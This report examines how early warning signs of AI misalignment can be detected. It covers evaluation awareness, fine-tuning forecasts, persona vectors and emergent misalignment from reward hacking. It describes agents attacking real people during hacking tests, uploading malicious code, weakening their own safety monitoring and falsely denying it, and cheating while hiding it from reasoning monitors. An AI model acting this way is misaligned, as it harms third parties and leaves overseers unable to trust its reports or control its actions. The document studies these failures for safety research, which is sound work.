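On some tasks, models do no better than guessing until they are large enough. Fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further on examples of one task, can sometimes make the ability appear in smaller models. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) used this effect to forecast when abilities will appear. The researchers fine-tuned small models on different amounts of data and measured how far each amount shifted the point at which the ability appeared. They then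 extrapolated to zero fine-tuning data to estimate when larger models would gain the ability without fine-tuning.

In some cases this correctly predicted the abilities of models trained with up to four times as much computing. That improved on waiting for the ability to appear, but leading developers' training runs were growing by about that factor every year in the early 2020s, so the warning covered roughly one generation of models. The tests were also standard ones, in subjects such as school mathematics and common sense, and the researchers already knew that larger models succeed at them.

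Fine-tuning, like heating a sample to age it faster, gives an accurate forecast only if the same mechanism produces the eventual result. A small model taught a task from examples may solve it differently from a large model that was never taught it. Fine-tuning also forecasts a model's capabilities, while safety claims often concern how it will behave.

Researchers now use fine-tuning to study dispositions too. Højmark and colleagues applied their method to a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, that others had trained to cheat on tests. Its behaviour shifted towards the grader's preference by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. This shows what an exaggerated form of the fault looks like, and that their method can detect it. But a model given the fault artificially can't show whether ordinary training will produce it in a later model.

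### When there is no system to test

Before anyone can test a model, someone has to decide whether to build it. Barrett and colleagues propose sorting such decisions by whether the system exists, whether people can test it, and whether it has a close precedent.

| The system | Where the evidence comes from | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Exists, and people can test it thoroughly | Direct measurement and operating experience | The answer itself |
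| Exists, but no test can cover everything it might meet | Tests within a limited range, similar systems, theories of extrapolation | Part of the answer |
| Does not exist yet, but is of a known kind | Predecessors, components, established theory | Whether the argument is reasonable, given precedent and theory |
| Does not exist and has no precedent | Analogies, historical rates, theoretical arguments | The quality of the reasoning and of the expert review |

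GPT-5.4 belongs in the second row, and a repository that has not yet received its first canister belongs in the third. Regulators routinely approve systems in the third row, so a sound decision does not always require a finished system. Barrett and colleagues put the superintelligence that Yudkowsky and Soares describe in the fourth row.

For the last two rows, they ask decision-makers to examine the argument's simplifications: what each one stands in for, whether anyone has shown that it is close enough to the truth or only asserted it, and whether the conclusion would still hold if it were wrong. They also want the decision redesigned so that people learn more before committing, through gradual deployment or added controls that make the system easier to test.

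They tried the approach on a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots working alongside people. The solution included physical safeguards that work however capable the agent is. The safety case also limited the probability of harm to 1 in 10,000, but the decision-maker in the trial did not understand where that number came from. Under the proposal, the decision-maker must resolve that gap, justify relying on someone who does understand the number, or decline to decide.

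The method is less developed for superintelligence. Barrett and colleagues sketched the argument but did not test whether a head of government could understand it well enough to act on it. They rather easily accepted some of the book's premises as close enough to the truth, including that a powerful misaligned AI will hide its misalignment until it is confident of winning. In support, they argued that current models have some awareness of their situation and that hiding would be logical. The Mythos case fits this premise because the model hid its cheating, but it is also a reason for doubt because the model hid it badly enough for people to find out.

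Gradual deployment, which they recommend, produces useful evidence only while people can still reverse a bad step. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that anyone could reverse the step across the break. If they are right, a decision-maker facing that step could only rely on the argument or choose not to build the system.

Much of the dispute is therefore about which row the next model belongs in. If capability rises in small, informative steps, each new model is a system of a known kind, and evidence from its predecessors deserves considerable weight. Developers could test this by publishing forecasts of a model's abilities and rates of misbehaviour before training it, based only on earlier models, and scoring them afterwards. Repeated accurate forecasts would justify placing the next ordinary release in the third row, while repeated misses would be a reason to stop doing so, even if every model so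 far had behaved well.

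## Early warning signs in AI systems that may recognise a test

The text a language model receives often contains clues that it is being tested, so the model may behave differently in a test, whereas copper corrodes at the same rate whether or not anyone plans to weigh it. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is in a test. If a model behaves well whenever it finds such clues, a good test result may be equally likely whether or not the model is safe, and the result's likelihood ratio is then 1.

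A clean record can be weak evidence of safety even if a model recognises only some of its tests. Suppose an unsafe model would do something visibly wrong in one test out of ten, but behaves well whenever it recognises a test. If it recognised none, it would have almost no chance of passing 1,000 tests, and a clean record would be overwhelming evidence of safety. If it recognises 99% of them, only about ten of the 1,000 tests provide any evidence. The model then has a 37% chance of passing them all, so a clean record has a likelihood ratio of only 2.7 in favour of safety. If it recognises 99.9%, the ratio falls to 1.1.

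Recognising a test can also make a model's bad behaviour harder to interpret. A model that thinks it is in a simulation may break rules that it would respect if it thought real people could get hurt, and it may be wrong about being in a simulation.

### Telling tests from real use

In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well models can tell tests from real use. They asked nine leading models to classify 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. They scored the models by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work.

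Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12 newer models and 746 transcripts. Models respond differently to the wording of a question, so the team searched for the wording that worked best for each model. Scores ran from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average ratings for tests and real conversations are about one standard deviation apart for the weakest models and 1.7 apart for the strongest.

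Models seem to get better at recognising tests as they improve. Among the models tested from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest did best. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025) found that larger open models detect tests better, following a power law. The study covered only a few model families, so the exact curve deserves little trust, but the upward trend matches the results from the three companies.

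Some of the cues that models respond to have nothing to do with testing. Li and colleagues found that the identity of the model that wrote a transcript explained 11% of the variation in ratings of real conversations. Every model they asked rated conversations with one Claude model as the most like real use.

OpenAI's own tests were much easier to spot. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its earlier work and asked it to classify them. They also searched the model's written reasoning for signs that it had suspected a test or thought about how someone would oversee or score it.

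| Measure | Traditional tests | Real ChatGPT conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 98.9–100% | 5.4% |
| Reasoning said it was in an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| Reasoning about oversight or scoring | 0.8–76% | 0.12% |

The clues were mostly crude, such as exam-style questions. Some of the real conversations that the model misclassified came from users who were informally testing it or wanted help with schoolwork. When the team replayed real conversations instead, all three rates came within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use, which is another reason to build tests from production data.

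These figures mainly measure whether a model can recognise a test when asked. A model that can do so may never consider the question unprompted, or may consider it and behave no differently. Li and colleagues therefore treat their scores as an upper bound on spontaneous recognition. This assumes the models answered honestly, which nobody has checked.

### What developers have reported

In October 2025 Anthropic declined to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios designed to elicit blackmail and other crimes. The model's outputs had often identified the scenarios as tests, and the company suspected that the model also recognised tests without saying so. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic as writing that it does not trust the results to represent behaviour in real extreme situations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that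 an outside evaluator later declined to give any verdict on another leading model's alignment for much the same reason. In February 2026 the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) listed the growing difficulty of reliable testing before release among the main developments of the past year.

Whether awareness changes behaviour is less clear. Anthropic wrote that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being in a test much more often than earlier models, but that this had shown "only modest behavioral effects". For later models, the company examined the models' internal activity as well as their words. An AI investigator looked for signs that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice, and a second AI model scored the evidence. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this method found such signs in 43% of audit transcripts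 for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

The pseudonymous cheema fairly objects that Anthropic barely estimates how much the model's choices changed, or in which direction. The audit is too reassuring if awareness of being tested improved the model's conduct in 43% of transcripts, and too harsh if it made the model careless because nothing seemed real.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) cites the company's experience with its earlier models as one argument against severe hidden misalignment. It also lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes. If earlier models also recognised their tests, their good record is weaker evidence of newer models' alignment than it seems.

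### Changing what a model believes

Researchers can measure the effect of test recognition directly by changing the evidence a model has about its situation. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) gave models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, with and without an added sentence stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the sentence, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%.

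peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers one sentence in one task. Across a set of such temptations Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, a third as often as the next best model. But outside them it seemed to exploit weak grading and overstate its results about as much as Opus 5.5 did. At least some of the recent fall in measured cheating may therefore come from better recognition of the bait.

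In a more serious case, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found in July 2026 that AI agents had acted against real people and organisations during a test of hacking skills. UK AISI's *Incident Report* states that the institute ran such tests at the time under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that internet access is no longer standard in AISI's hacking tests, and that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it tried to get malicious code into the software of someone unconnected to the test. Its reasoning described the people it was targeting as personas in the exercise.

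Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether that belief explained the attack. They added evidence to the model's notes that the target was a real person outside the exercise, then let the model continue in a simulation from just before the attack.

| Change to the notes | What Mythos 5 said when asked | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| About 4 pieces of evidence | Usually, that the attack was harmful and out of bounds | Kept attacking |
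| 16 pieces of evidence | The same, more consistently | Attacked in every run |
| 16 pieces, plus an instruction not to attack | Not part of this comparison | Attacked in 3 of 25 runs |

The attack continued after the mistaken belief was corrected, so the belief looks more like an excuse than the cause. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about a different incident, in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. More evidence that the setting was real made the model more willing to admit possible harm, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model, shown single pieces of that evidence without the rest of the task, were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system.

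So a model's behaviour need not depend on what it says about being in a test. The reruns were also simulations, so a model that suspected this was right. Järviniemi and colleagues' method works worst on the newest models. They left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the comparison because it suspected a simulation too often for them to trust the result, and they think suspicion of an alignment test may partly explain why Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked.

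### Where else to look

Besides test scores, developers can look for early warnings in incidents, activity inside the network, and small faults that might grow into larger ones. The four tests of an early indicator apply to these signs as they do to copper.

| Indicator | On the path to serious failure? | Active now? | Measurable? | Different reading if the model is unsafe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
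| Incidents | Yes, if stronger models keep the same habits | Yes | Only when someone finds them | Partly, since stubborn and malicious models break many of the same rules |
| Internal signals | Only if the signal drives behaviour | Yes, for traits the model already has | With access to the network | In small experiments; unknown for serious failures |
| Small faults that spread | Yes, in experiments | During training | Yes | Depends on what the model learned from the fault |

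### Incidents as precursors

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). These cases disprove any claim that its agents always stay within their limits, but they don't give a failure rate, because the count has no denominator and depends on how hard the company looked.

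Anthropic's searches illustrate the second problem. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of hacking exercises and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems. That scan missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth. A later search of 481 million transcripts found the same four and nothing else as severe. AISI's nine runs out of 43 do give a rate of 21% (plausible range about 11 to 35%), but only for one model in one unusually permissive exercise.

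Four days after the Fortune report, OpenAI described two more cases, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI suggested that this could be benign over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

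An over-persistent agent keeps pursuing its task past the point where it should stop. An agent with a harmful aim wants something its developers don't. Both will break a rule that keeps them from finishing a task, so each such case is about equally likely under either explanation (a likelihood ratio near 1), and 19 cases are no more informative than one. If each case were instead 1.2 times as likely under a harmful aim, 19 independent cases would favour that explanation by 32 to 1. But agents that share a developer and much of their training don't produce independent cases.

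More useful evidence would be misbehaviour that doesn't help complete the task, secret cooperation between copies, or attempts to hide from the developer. Anthropic found none of these in its four incidents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 also reports that the model worked around safeguards in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, and did so to complete the user's task. These findings favour over-persistence only moderately, because a capable model with a harmful aim might wait for a better opportunity. The false denial at OpenAI suggests a harmful aim, but training that rewards reports of success could also produce such a denial.

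A model's behaviour is hard to interpret even with a full transcript. In July, Anthropic called the first three incidents closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. After its reruns, the company withdrew that reading and described the behaviour as recklessness and biased reasoning.

Anthropic had reported milder examples of misalignment before the recent cases, but drew the connection only afterwards. Claude Mythos Preview had searched for users' credentials, and Claude Fable 5 had reasoned its way into fixing prices in a business simulation after calling the practice unethical. Anthropic's audits before release gave no warning of misalignment as severe as in the recent cases, which outside evaluators caught and its internal tests did not. Mythos Preview's most worrying behaviour emerged only in monitored use inside the company, after the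 model had passed a 24-hour review, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*.

### Signals inside the network

A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations, and researchers can look for patterns in them that correspond to a trait. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues prompted a model to display a trait, such as malice or flattery, and then to avoid it. Subtracting the average activations gives a direction:

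persona vector = average activation with the trait − average activation without it

They then fine-tuned two small open models on various sets of flawed data and measured how far each model's activations had shifted along the vector. The shift correlated with how strongly the model displayed the trait after training, with coefficients between 0.76 and 0.97. Squaring these shows that the shift accounts for 58 to 94% of the variation in the trait.

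The researchers could also measure the training data before using it and forecast which datasets would produce the trait. Neither incidents nor ordinary audits allow this kind of prediction. However, the researchers forecast only traits they had named in advance, in models of seven or eight billion parameters, after training on data that was mostly designed to cause the trait. Nobody has used a persona vector to forecast a serious failure in a deployed model. The vectors also overlap, so a shift along one can accompany a change in a different trait.

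Evaluation awareness also has an internal direction, but it has been a poor predictor of what models say. Heidari and colleagues derived one from 16 pairs of prompts in each of six open models. At the best layer, it separated real conversations from test questions with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model. However, its correlation with how clearly each answer showed awareness of a test stayed below 0.19, mostly no better than for a random direction. At least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign of awareness.

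Yet when the researchers artificially strengthened the signal in four of the models, their answers mentioned tests more often. A signal can therefore influence behaviour without being useful for predicting it in ordinary conditions. Very few answers expressed awareness, which makes a strong correlation difficult to find, so the lack of one doesn't show that the signal is meaningless. But a developer couldn't rely on the signal to identify answers influenced by a suspicion of testing.

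Internal signals were also of limited help after the Mythos 5 incident. Anthropic says they weakly suggested a mismatch between what the model stated and its internal state. This evidence came from investigating a known event, so it was not an early warning.

### Small faults that spread

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. The effect disappeared when the training examples kept the same code but the requests said it was for teaching.

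MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic found something similar in more realistic training (*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, 2025). They told a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks where cheating worked. At about the time it learned to cheat, it also began to behave worse on unrelated tests, and in one of them it tried to sabotage safety research in 12% of attempts. Standard safety training on chats made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

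Cheating is common, happens during training and is fairly easy to count, so it can be tracked early. But the rate of cheating alone doesn't predict whether the model will misbehave in other ways. When the instructions presented cheating as acceptable, the model cheated just as much, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90%.

A milder form of this has since appeared in the training of a released model. According to Anthropic, some of Mythos 5.1's training tasks accidentally rewarded guessing passwords and other credentials, and related cheating spread to tasks outside the training set. The company removed the faulty tasks from future training runs. This partly confirms the 2025 experiments, which had given good reason to expect some spread, but here one kind of cheating led to another, not to sabotage.

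The Mythos 5 incidents had not been predicted. Anthropic searched the model's training for the origin of its biased reasoning and found no single cause. Examples of such reasoning appeared in reinforcement learning, but they didn't become more frequent during training, which would have been expected if the tasks were rewarding it. It is plausible that the reasoning spread from small faults, but nobody has established this. In related evidence, reward-seeking grew over one training run of OpenAI's o3, but this doesn't connect that tendency to a later serious incident either.

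### Training the sign away

Developers who find a warning sign want to remove it. But training penalises what they measure, so a model can avoid the penalty either by losing the underlying fault or by no longer showing it.

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI demonstrated the second outcome in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025). Their model often wrote in its reasoning that it intended to cheat. Penalising these statements during training largely removed them, but the model continued to cheat. Anyone monitoring only its reasoning would have concluded that the cheating had nearly stopped.

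An invented example shows how training away a warning sign makes its absence less reassuring. Suppose one model in five has a dangerous fault, and the sign appears in 90% of the faulty models and 5% of the sound ones. If a model doesn't show the sign, the chance that it has the fault drops from 20% to 2.6%. Now suppose a developer trains every model until the sign is gone, which repairs half of the faulty models but only hides the fault in the rest. The training has halved the number of faulty models, but a model without the sign now has a 10% chance of being faulty instead of 2.6%. Training would have to repair 87% of the faulty models for the sign's absence to be as reassuring as it was before.

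Silencing is harder to detect when a model can tell it is being tested. In 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI trained o3 to avoid covert rule-breaking, and the rate of this behaviour in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. The trained model also more often mentioned that it was being tested, and their experiments indicated that this awareness itself reduced the misbehaviour. The training probably improved the model, but by less than the fall in the rate suggests.

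Developers can protect an indicator by keeping it out of training. Anthropic says that, except where noted, its alignment tests share no tools, prompts or detailed scenarios with its training, and its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) includes a section on contamination of the evidence. This separation is necessary but can weaken. If a company changes its training after every bad score and releases the first version that passes, it is selecting models by the test even though no model has trained on it.

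The tests that Anthropic added after the incidents have the same problem. In a recreation of one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, but only after stating, correctly, that the setting was simulated, so even the 30% figure is hard to apply to real use. Anthropic also found that adding more alignment tasks to training reduced biased reasoning on a held-out test, which is better evidence of a repair than the results of the recreation.

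Biased reasoning can also cause a monitor to fail, even if the model was never trained against that monitor. Anthropic found that its monitors of written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they also treated the model's claims about a simulation as true. In Anthropic's tests, monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour.

### The case for ordinary error

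A sceptic can accept all of these incidents and still think they reveal little about stronger systems. In the hacking exercises, models were told to attack something, ran for many hours with safeguards off, and, in Anthropic's four cases, were wrongly told that they had no internet access. One model attacked a real company because it shared a name with the fictional target. That resembles an accident more than a plot, and it fits Hägele and colleagues' finding that long tasks produce more erratic failures. More capable models should understand their situation better and make fewer such mistakes.

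The sceptic is right that these incidents are poor evidence of a hidden harmful aim, and may also be right that many of the simpler errors will disappear. But the reruns are evidence against the idea that Mythos 5 merely misunderstood. A confused model should stop when it gets better information, and this one kept attacking after it could correctly say that the attack would hurt a real person. Järviniemi and colleagues found that six of the seven models they compared often attacked in situations where, when asked, the models said an attack would cause real harm. The size of this gap between what the models said and did depended on the wording of the question, and for three of the six the gap was much less clear when the researchers asked only whether the target was real.

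Greater understanding therefore wouldn't necessarily remove the problem. An over-persistent model with no hidden aim also becomes more dangerous as it gains skill and access and takes on longer tasks, because it can get past more of the obstacles that would have stopped a weaker one. After the incidents, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low in its system card for Mythos 5.1.

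The two views lead to different forecasts, which developers could record before the next release. If the failures are mostly confusion, plainly telling a more capable model that a target is real and off limits should stop it almost every time, even in long tasks where it has no other way to succeed. If they come from a habit of finishing the task no matter what, the model will give the right answer when asked but sometimes carry on anyway. If a model suspects it is being tested every time, neither result would show which view is right, and investigators would have to rely on monitoring real use.
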